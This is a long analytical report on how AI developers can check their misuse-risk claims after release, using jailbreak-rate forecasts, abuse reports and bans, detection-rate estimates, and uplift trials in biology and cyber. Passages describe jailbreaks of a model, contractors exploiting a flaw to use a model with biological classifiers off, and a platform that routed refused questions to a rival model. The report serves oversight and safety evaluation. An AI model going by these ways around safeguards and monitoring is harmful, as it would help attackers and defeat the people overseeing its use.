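To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the most effective request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

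In forecasts of how many requests would exceed a given elicitation probability, the Gumbel method was off by a factor of six or seven on average, while the bell curve was off by a factor of 2,000 or more. The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one request succeeds if users send each request once. This chance can be high even if each request is unlikely to succeed. For example, if 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of 20 on average.

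Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each request and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in them. They correctly predicted whether the most effective request would work more than half the time in 75% of cases.

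A developer could publish a forecast of this kind as a validation criterion, meaning a prediction of what its usage data will show if its safeguards are as good as it says. In the example, the line implies that about one request in 2.6 million has an elicitation probability above 10%. After release, the developer could take a million harmful requests from its logs, sample many answers to each, and count the requests above 10%. It should expect about 0.4 such requests, with a chance of less than one in 1,000 of finding four or more. But these forecasts are typically off by a factor of six, so it should allow for an expected count of 2.3. It would then find four or more about 20% of the time, but eight or more only about once in 400 times. The developer could announce in advance that it will treat eight or more as a refutation. It should count copies of one shared jailbreak as a single case,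 because the calculation assumes that the requests are independent.

Sampling many answers to a million requests would take a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on requests that are unlikely to be among the most effective. A more serious limitation is that they drew test and deployment requests from the same source, whereas real attackers learn from refusals and change their approach. If the count is higher than forecast, the developer may not know whether the extrapolation was wrong or the attackers adapted, but in either case its safeguards are weaker in use than it predicted. They also suggest updating the forecast continually from live data, which would make it less vulnerable to changes in attackers' behavior.

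### What a rise in jailbreaks refutes

If attackers can evade safeguards faster than a developer assumed, the developer's claim about the safeguards is false, but its claims about the number of attempts and the model's abilities may still be true. For example, a jailbreak for one of Anthropic's weaker models would not contradict the company's argument that those models lack the necessary capability.

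The overall estimate may also still hold. In the example, the shared jailbreak pushes the added risk above the limit if there are ten attempts a year. With only two attempts, the model would add 0.02 successes a year, which is still acceptable. A developer could therefore keep its rating after its safeguards fail, but it would need evidence that there are few attempts. It would also have to consider whether the jailbreak will encourage more people to try.

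Some claims about safeguards are too weak for any jailbreak to refute. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It added that narrow jailbreaks affect every safeguard in the industry and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. This candid assessment is compatible with a jailbreak of either kind at any time after release.

Within days of Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke it. According to CNAS, Anthropic described the finding as a potential narrow jailbreak for which it had only "verbal evidence", while the US government stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. The government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*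 reports that the government lifted the restriction 19 days later and the model returned with additional safeguards. The two sides had no agreed way to decide whether the jailbreak showed that the safeguards were inadequate. A specific prediction from Anthropic would have given them a test, for instance that in the first six months no outside team would get the model to answer every request in a fixed harmful set with less than 100 hours of work.

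## Abuse reports, account bans and threat intelligence

A jailbreak does harm only if somebody uses it, so a developer also has to check how many people try. People who misuse a model on the developer's servers have to send it requests, and the developer can search those requests for misuse. The cases found this way are the most direct evidence about *a*, the number of attempts a year in the uplift model, but the developer will always miss some attempts.

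### From a flag to a published case

Most cases start when software flags something a user wrote. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists that scan what users write for signs of harm. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context and decide whether to dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for closer investigation. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

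Developers also search stored conversations, and they receive reports from users, the police and each other. For instance, when Anthropic found that the operators of a network of fake dating apps were using several companies' models, it passed its findings to the other companies.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes one biological case from the first flag onwards. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, because the application described civilian researchers working at a military institute.

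The investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform disguised its location and used a "zero data retention" service, which does not store conversations. Its developers had also built a fallback that used a competitor's model for questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through new accounts and identities, and Claude was helping to edit the virus project's research papers.

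In the uplift model, the ban added only days to the time needed to evade safeguards. The platform also sent refused questions to another company's model. Equation 4 is based on the assumption that users do not do this, but it is about novices and these users were professionals, so the case casts doubt on the assumption without refuting it.

It is also unclear how many attempts the case adds to *a*. The count could be one, for the platform or the virus project, or dozens, for the scientists. It could also be zero, because Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

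### What the companies publish

The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. Distillation here means covertly using Claude's answers to train another company's model.

The other four biological cases also involve working scientists. In one, a scientist spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In another, a scientist used Claude through a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and had it draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was on the virus family that includes smallpox. In the remaining two, scientists were redesigning venoms and toxins in state-supported programmes, largely with medical aims. Anthropic withholds the names of the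 institutions and countries.

Apart from one distillation case, all the misuse involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the newer and more powerful Fable and Mythos. The bird flu researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers blocked the subject on stronger models. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. The smallpox-family application ran entirely on Opus 5, and the classifiers allowed it because it focused on weakening the virus. They also allowed most of the toxin work, because Anthropic designed them to keep novices away from known weapons. The absence of Fable 5 from the biological cases is weak evidence that its stricter safeguards work, since the model was available for only part of the period and Anthropic can report only what it detects.

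Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. For biology, it does not give the total number of attempts, bans or flags. The closest figure it gives is roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, found in a search of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. Multiplying this by twelve would not give an annual figure, because research projects last for months and many would be counted more than once.

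OpenAI's recent reports cover other kinds of misuse. The latest, from October 2026, is about influence operations. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operators used ChatGPT to help run a fake research organisation in Latin America, while an Iranian group invented journalists. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, concerns two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, are mostly about scams and influence operations. None of these reports includes a biological case, but OpenAI may have found cases that it did not publish. Anthropic wrote in September that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of potential biological weapons misuse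 on its own platform.

Google can find attackers who have never used its model Gemini, because it also investigates break-ins at other organisations. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses evidence from Gemini use and from these investigations. In November, Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack carried out entirely by AI. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, the hackers' system compares software before and after a repair, infers which flaw was fixed, then writes and launches an attack. The investigators found comments in the system's code and victims' data on a server, evidence that exists outside any AI company's account records.

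### A ban before an attack

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and six people at a school, then died by suicide. DW reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, which the company confirmed. According to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, OpenAI said it had identified the account through automated tools and human investigations that look for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities".

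About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it, and the activity did not meet the company's criteria for an imminent threat, according to Fortune (2026). Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). The attacker had evaded the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only when the police announced the attacker's name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

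British Columbia has since sued OpenAI. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested this allegation. In November, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quoted some of the chatbot's replies, but these do not establish whether the chatbot made a difference to the attack.

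The case shows that developers can't count a ban as a prevented attempt. It isn't evidence that OpenAI's detectors were useless, since they had flagged someone who went on to kill. But a developer that assumed banned users stay away would have been wrong in this case, and it would not have found the mistake in its own records until the police named the attacker.

How well a ban predicts future violence depends on how many similar bans there are. If one user banned for violent content goes on to kill, the risk per banned user is one in 10,000 when the company bans 10,000 such users a year, but one in 100 when it bans only 100. In the second case, the police would probably want to hear about every banned user. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, but not the number of bans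 for violence or the number of referrals to the police.

In a February letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI wrote that it had made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the attacker's first account to the police. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the minister wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Such a review could show how many other cases OpenAI did not refer to the police because of its old criteria, but it would miss people the software never flagged. Looser criteria also make referrals harder to compare over time, because the number of referrals will rise even if users' behavior does not change.

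### Why case reports are not rates

Better detection can also raise case counts when misuse has not increased. Suppose 100 people a year try to misuse a model, and new classifiers raise the share that the developer detects from 20% to 60%. Recorded cases would triple from 20 to 60, and would still rise to 30 if the number of attackers fell by half. Otto reports that Google counted 22 software flaws in August 2026 that attackers had exploited before the software's makers knew of them, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. Attackers may have become more active, or investigators may have become better at noticing them, but the totals alone don't show which.

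Turning a count into a rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of users or conversations the developer searched. Published case studies can't supply the count either, because companies choose which cases to publish. If a company prefers novel cases, an attack method may disappear from its reports just as the method becomes common.

Even a complete list depends on what the company counts. OpenAI explains in a child-safety report that it may submit several reports about the same user or the same image, so its 126,597 reports do not represent that many offenders. A reseller creates the opposite problem by hiding many users behind one account. Companies also have to decide which scientific projects count as misuse, and a broader definition will produce more cases. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Cornell computer scientist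 John Thickstun calls it uncomfortable that companies make such value judgements without democratic oversight.

### Under-reporting in drug safety

Medical researchers have measured how many cases a reporting system can miss. Doctors and patients can report suspected harm from a drug to regulators, but often they don't. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies of this under-reporting from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Even in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

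Because of these differences, no standard multiplier can correct a count. Ten reports represent about 56 reactions if 82% of reactions go unreported, but 500 if 98% do. Finding the true number requires measuring the detection probability of the particular system that produced the reports.

The percentages do not apply to AI developers. Software can screen conversations without waiting for a report, which should improve detection, but attackers, unlike most patients, try to hide. A developer can still borrow the method of searching a limited group thoroughly. It could have its best reviewers and classifiers examine a random sample of one in 1,000 stored conversations. If they found three harmful conversations that routine monitoring had missed, there would be about 3,000 such conversations in the whole collection. But if there were only ten harmful conversations in a year, the sample would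 contain none of them about 99% of the time.

### Estimating what the detectors miss

For rare kinds of misuse, a developer can plant test attempts. A red team opens ordinary accounts and behaves like attackers, while the staff who review flags do not know which accounts are tests. The share of tests that staff find estimates the detection probability. A flag that a reviewer dismisses should count as a miss, since a real attacker would have escaped.

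The hypothetical developer expects ten attempts a year, and its risk reaches the limit at 50. Suppose it plants 50 test attempts and its staff find ten of them, a detection probability of about 20%. If they also find two real attempts that year, the best estimate is ten real attempts in total, as the developer expected. But with only one year of data, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only an average of more than about 6.3 detected attempts a year. At a detection probability of 20%, that still allows 31 attempts a year. The detection probability could also be as low as about 11%, which would allow 56 attempts and put the developer over its limit. If staff had found 100 out of 500 tests, the lowest plausible detection probability would be about 17%, and the two real cases would allow at most 38 attempts.

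The accuracy of these figures depends on how closely the red team imitates real attackers. If the testers are clumsier, staff will catch a larger share of them than of real attackers, and the developer will overestimate its detection probability and underestimate the number of attempts.

Ecologists use capture-recapture to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and check what share of a later catch has marks. A developer can do something similar, without having to imitate anyone, by comparing the cases that two separate detectors find.

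Suppose a classifier finds 40 cases and an offline review of the same conversations finds 30, with 12 in common. The classifier caught 12 of the review's 30 cases, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all cases, there must be 100 in total:

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that the two detectors found and m is the number they have in common. Together they found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different cases, so they missed about 42. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 12 shared cases. A standard 95% interval runs from about 65 to 130.

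The formula assumes that the second detector is equally likely to find a case whether or not the first one found it. In practice, careless users are probably easier for both to find. Suppose there are 40 careless users and 100 careful ones. Each detector finds half of the careless users, while the classifier finds 20% of the careful ones and the review finds 10%. If the detectors work independently within each group, then on average the classifier again finds 40 cases and the review 30, with 12 in common. The formula still gives 100 users, but there are 140, and the detectors miss 82 of them.

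If some users are invisible to both detectors, the error has no upper limit, because another 1,000 of them would not change any number in the formula. A developer whose detectors share blind spots should therefore treat 100 as an underestimate.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If investigators don't notice that some cases on the two lists involve the same person, they might count eight matches instead of 12, and the estimate would rise to 150. The estimate can also be too high if the classifier triggers immediate bans, because banned users leave less evidence for the review to find. It is therefore best to run both detectors on the same stored conversations and to link accounts that belong to the same person before comparing the lists.

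Detectors that observe different things are likely to share fewer blind spots. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group that used Claude and attacked its targets through hotel wifi, and Microsoft had published a report on that method in July 2026. If AI companies and the firms that investigate break-ins compared complete lists of such cases, they could estimate how many cases both groups had missed. This would be much harder for biological misuse, because someone still planning an attack has no victims who could put the case on a second list.

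### Which claims the cases can refute

Confirmed cases set a minimum for the number of attempts. If a developer assumes at most ten attempts a year and investigators confirm 25 independent attempts in one year, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, however likely the developer is to detect an attempt. A low count can support the assumption only if the developer knows that likelihood.

A single case can refute a claim about who uses the model. The September cases would contradict any safety case that assumed state-supported virologists do not use Claude. They are weak evidence about Anthropic's February rating for known biological weapons, which concerns less capable attackers. They matter more for its rating for novel weapons, which relied on the models being unable to give experts enough help. By September, the company had written that for today's models "the evidence is no longer certain",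 and it had put stronger safeguards on recent models such as Fable 5. The cases show that experts working on dangerous pathogens want to use those models, but not how much the models would help them.

The developer cannot test other claims because it cannot see the relevant users. Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries, a rule that the same work in a supported country would not have broken. Conversations that nobody stores are a larger gap. A classifier may still block a request as it arrives, but investigators cannot read the conversation later. If half of all attempts go through services that store nothing, and the developer detects none of those and 60% of the others, its overall detection probability is only 30%. Attackers who know about the gap will prefer such services, which lowers that probability further.

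Developers can't monitor models that people download and run on their own computers. The attackers in Google's November report combined leading commercial models with locally hosted ones, so the commercial models' developers could have seen at most part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that attackers may use different models at different stages.

Distillation can extend this blind spot to abilities that came from a closely monitored model. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. Its researchers found that distilled models can help people acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and the original model's safeguards do not carry over. If somebody used such a model in an attack, Claude would have contributed to the harm, but the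 attacker might never have had an Anthropic account to ban.

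## Uplift trials and investigations of real incidents

Even if every case in an abuse report is accurate, a developer can still believe that its model adds little to attackers' chances of success, because attackers who used the model might have succeeded without it. Researchers can test this belief with controlled trials in which some people get a model and others don't, and investigators can try to work out what a model contributed to a real attack.

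### What would have happened without the model

For a single attack, the question is whether the same person, with the same skills, money and time, would have failed without the model. Nobody can observe both versions of events, so trials compare groups. Suppose people succeed with probability p₁ if they have the model and p₀ if they don't. The model then adds p₁ − p₀ to the average chance of success. Of the people who succeed with the model, the share who would have failed without it is at least

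(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

In the hypothetical developer's example, attackers succeed 0.6% of the time with the guarded model and 0.5% without AI, so at least one in six of those who succeed with the model would have failed without it. The share is exactly one in six if the model never causes anyone to fail. It is higher if bad advice ruins some attempts, because those failures offset some of the successes the model made possible. A trial that finds no average effect therefore doesn't prove that the model made no difference to anyone.

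An uplift estimate also has to specify what the attacker would have used instead. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report counts harm relative to a world where attackers had only the kinds of tools available in 2023. Testing that claim requires a control group without modern AI, whereas testing a claim about marginal risk requires one that can use rival models. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had worked on uplift trials and found that some control groups had only basic internet search while others could consult human experts.

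The choice of comparison group limits what a trial can show. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. A comparison between two models can't establish that, because both might help equally. Supporting that conclusion would require a group with only internet access, or evidence that the plans from both groups would have failed.

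### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on biology, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without written protocols. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

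Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. After seeing the data, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. When the results appeared in February 2026, the newest model available at the start of the trial was nearly eight months old.

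Tasks at a computer gave a very different result in the same month. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which were nine or ten months old at publication, raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17% (odds ratio 4.16, interval 2.63 to 6.87). However, only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests, which made up six of the eight sets of tasks. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK AI Security Institute also found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as the internet alone did.

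One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which models can't pass on in text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list of 17 and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded, so lack of manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, which makes the success rate among them 41% (12 of 29). Those 29 may have been the more capable participants, but much of the failure still happened before any manual skill was needed, at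 a step where the models often gave wrong advice.

A trial can also miss an effect because its tasks are too easy. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people in which Claude gave no visible advantage. Everyone, including those who had only the internet, did surprisingly well on the fairly basic protocols, which left little room for Claude to improve their results.

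Amazon's researchers ran a larger planning trial that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's instructions sometimes matched an expert's, but that the researchers could confirm material uplift over public tools only for radiological attacks. They measured separately how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve one they had written the day before. The second measurement is weaker because no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day.

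### People attacking computer networks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND tested 157 people on three simulated multi-step cyberattacks, and half the participants could use 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and the effects on completion were generally not statistically significant. The results came out in May 2026, nine months after GPT-5's release.

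A smaller trial with a newer model found much more uplift. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people by their experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a network, with permission, to find its weaknesses. One member of each pair could use Claude Code, an agent that carries out tasks on a computer, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. After eight hours, the people with AI averaged 66 points for the weaknesses they found, and the others averaged 27. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI found weaknesses in the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without, a difference of 50 percentage points (95% interval about 20 to 70, ignoring the matching).

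The same agent working alone scored 76 points but never got into the internal network. Someone working without AI got the highest score, 158. So the total score is a poor guide to how far an intruder would get, and a developer that tested only the agent would have missed what people achieved with it.

### Testing the assumed success curve

In the uplift model, the chance of success rises with the time a person spends, and a trial measures one point on that curve. The control group in the laboratory trial tests p_none, the curve without AI, at eight weeks. The other group tests p_unguarded, because the classifiers were off. To test p_guarded, researchers have to leave the safeguards on and let people try to get around them, or supply a jailbreak and add the time it takes to find one. Anthropic ran an internal trial with a jailbreak in 2025 and took the result as further evidence that jailbreaks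 can make answers much worse.

A trial run after release can refute the curve that a developer assumed beforehand. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Five of 76 people in the internet group and four of 77 in the model group did. If the assumed rates had been right, the chance of results that low would have been about 0.2% for the internet group and far less than one in a billion for the model group. Both assumptions were therefore wrong. But the ratio between the assumed rates, 2.15, lies inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial did not refute the expectation that models would double the success rate.

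For the uplift model, the difference matters more than the ratio. The researchers expected models to add about 22 percentage points, but the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7. A developer would therefore have to lower an estimate of 22 points but could keep an estimate of 5.

The hypothetical developer assumes that its unguarded model makes success six times as likely, and its risk would reach the limit if that factor were ten. The laboratory result would rule out both figures if an attack consisted only of the tasks tested, but the trial left out stages such as obtaining the materials. If a model made success 2.6 times as likely in the laboratory and four times as likely in the other stages, the overall factor would be slightly more than ten.

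None of this is strong evidence about the developer's next model, because each model has its own success curve. Four weeks after publishing its cyber trial, RAND published a retest of the same challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that Claude Code, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved all of them in less than an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. The retest had no control group, but one was hardly necessary for the harder attacks, since almost nobody in the original trial had completed them in eight hours. A developer that had cited the first result to support releasing a 2026 model would have been badly wrong.

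A positive result usually stays valid longer than a null result, since newer models are seldom less capable. It can become outdated if safeguards improve or if the control group's tools catch up. Before reusing a null result, a developer should at least check whether the new model still makes the mistakes that hindered participants. Rodriguez and colleagues ran this check for the laboratory trial and found that 2026 models no longer made several of the most damaging errors.

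### Determined attackers and ordinary users

Trials may understate what a determined attacker could do with a model. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those given models never uploaded an image to one. In the computer-based trial, the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices missed much of the help available. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected that a person who gets nowhere with AI might succeed after six months of practice. Another pointed out that a trial has to restrict people to particular pathways and cannot rule out uplift on the others.

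Some evidence points the other way. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73), although that range allows for a considerable benefit. RAND's figures and a hacking contest described in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* also suggest that skilled attackers may gain less than novices. In the contest, about 73% of the teams with AI solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others, and the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But the teams were not assigned at random, so the gap may partly reflect who signed up to use AI.

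Trials may also overstate the uplift that attackers get in real use. Researchers often switch off safeguards that an attacker would have to get past. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three further attempts. But this obstacle may be small, since about 90% of the participants with models in the study by Zhang and colleagues showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Control groups can also be unrealistic, because researchers bar them from using any AI, while an attacker refused by one company can try another.

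A more serious problem is that the trials leave out obstacles a real attacker would face. The laboratory trial provided equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Most cyber exercises have no defenders. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people with AI strayed outside the systems they had permission to attack, compared with two of the 20 without. In a real company, such activity might expose an intruder. Sperisen and colleagues add that such exercises leave out the help AI gives defenders.

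The same trial can overstate the risk in some ways and understate it in others, as the laboratory trial probably did by providing a laboratory but little practice with AI. A developer that describes a trial as cautious therefore has to explain why it expects the errors that overstate the risk to be larger.

### What an investigation needs

Real incidents involve real attackers and obstacles, but they have no control group. Investigators have to reconstruct what would have happened without the model. To do this, they need the attacker's conversations with the model, evidence of their earlier skills, and estimates of what a search engine would have supplied and how much time the model saved.

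Conversations with a model may not show what a person actually did. In the laboratory trial, records of what people requested suggested that nearly all of them had chosen correctly, but only their notebooks showed what they had used. Investigators therefore have to compare the model's answers with what the attacker did. They can then put the same questions to a search engine, or time people with similar skills doing the same task without the model.

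Anthropic examined 832 cases of cyber misuse for which it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. It found that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. A developer can only partly infer attackers' skills from its own logs, so the logs alone may not show whether the attackers could have managed those stages without AI.

Anthropic had the logs for one of the best documented cyber cases, an espionage campaign that it detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had Claude direct open-source hacking tools against many organisations at once, with little human involvement. The attackers were probably skilled, and anyone could download the tools, so they might have managed any one of the break-ins by hand. But people directing each step could not have attacked so many networks at the same time. Claude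 probably did little to help the group break into any given network but, despite making mistakes, greatly increased the number it could attack.

The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's September 2026 report is an easier case because Claude's help was mainly clerical. Claude may have saved the scientist time, but there is no sign that it gave them an ability they lacked.

It is still unclear whether the chatbot influenced the Tumbler Ridge shooter's decision to kill or the way the shooter prepared. Trials of technical skill don't help explain the decision to kill. An investigator would need the full conversations and evidence of the shooter's intentions before and after them.

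### A scale for the model's contribution

The scale in this table grades how much a model contributed to an attack or attempted attack. It is proposed here and is not an established standard.

| Grade | What investigators can show | Evidence they would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model consulted | The person asked the model about the attack | Conversations |
| 2. Help used but replaceable | The person acted on an answer that was just as easy to get elsewhere | Notes or tools that match the answer, and a search that finds the same information |
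| 3. Effort saved | The person would have done the same thing later or at greater cost | Times for similar people working without the model |
| 4. Probably decisive | Without the model, the attack would probably have failed or been much smaller | A known gap in the person's skills, and trials in which similar people fail without the model |
| 5. Necessary | The harm would not have happened without the model | Failed attempts before the person used the model, and no other tool or helper who could have filled the gap |

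On the public evidence, the Tumbler Ridge case reaches grade 1 and the bird flu case at most grade 3. Individual break-ins in the espionage campaign may also reach only grade 3, but the campaign as a whole reaches grade 4 because it would probably have been much smaller without AI.

Grades 1 and 2 are compatible with a claim of negligible uplift. Grade 3 contradicts a claim that the model saves attackers no significant time. If several such cases occur, the developer should also revise its success curves, because time saved raises the chance of success in the uplift model. A single well-supported case at grade 4 or 5 contradicts a claim that the model cannot significantly help people of that kind.

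If the developer has instead claimed that uplift is improbable, the strength of the evidence depends on the rate it estimated. The hypothetical developer estimates that its model adds 0.01 successful attacks a year. If that is right, the chance of a grade 5 attack in the first year is about 1%. If the true figure is 0.10, the chance is about 9.5%, so one such attack would favour the higher figure by nearly 10 to 1.

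The grade also depends on what investigators compare the case with. If an attacker needed AI but could have got the same help from rival models, the case is grade 5 compared with a world without AI and grade 2 compared with a world without the model the attacker used. Investigators should report both grades, the first for testing claims about absolute risk and the second for testing claims about marginal risk.

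Missing evidence usually lowers the grade. If the attacker used a service that stores no conversations, or ran a model on a private computer, investigators may find only that AI was involved and assign grade 1 to a case that deserves grade 5. A developer can count a low grade in its favour only if investigators had enough evidence to detect a larger contribution.

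## Discoveries that a safeguard was not running

Jailbreak tests and bug bounties cannot measure the risk from users for whom a safeguard is switched off. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a safeguard had been off for some users, and that it had raised a misuse rating after finding the problem. This is the clearest published case of a developer revising a misuse estimate after release.

### Eleven months without the biological classifiers

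AI companies pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, and use the results in training. Many of these people work for outside vendors, on websites that Anthropic calls human feedback platforms. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic from these platforms between May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, and April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

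The traffic carried a flag, meant only for internal use, that switched off the blocking. It also switched off the logging, so Anthropic's reviewers never received the requests that the classifiers should have caught.

The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the individuals and small groups covered by Anthropic's rating for known weapons. Anthropic concedes that an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer with one of these vendors before April 2026.

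An outside tip that April exposed a second failure involving the same vendors. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which gives software direct access to the models, and used it for things outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking their requests. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

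### What the retrospective scan could find

To check for misuse during the eleven months, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read what people had written on the platforms and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately ask for dangerous material. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had either harmful or harmless uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

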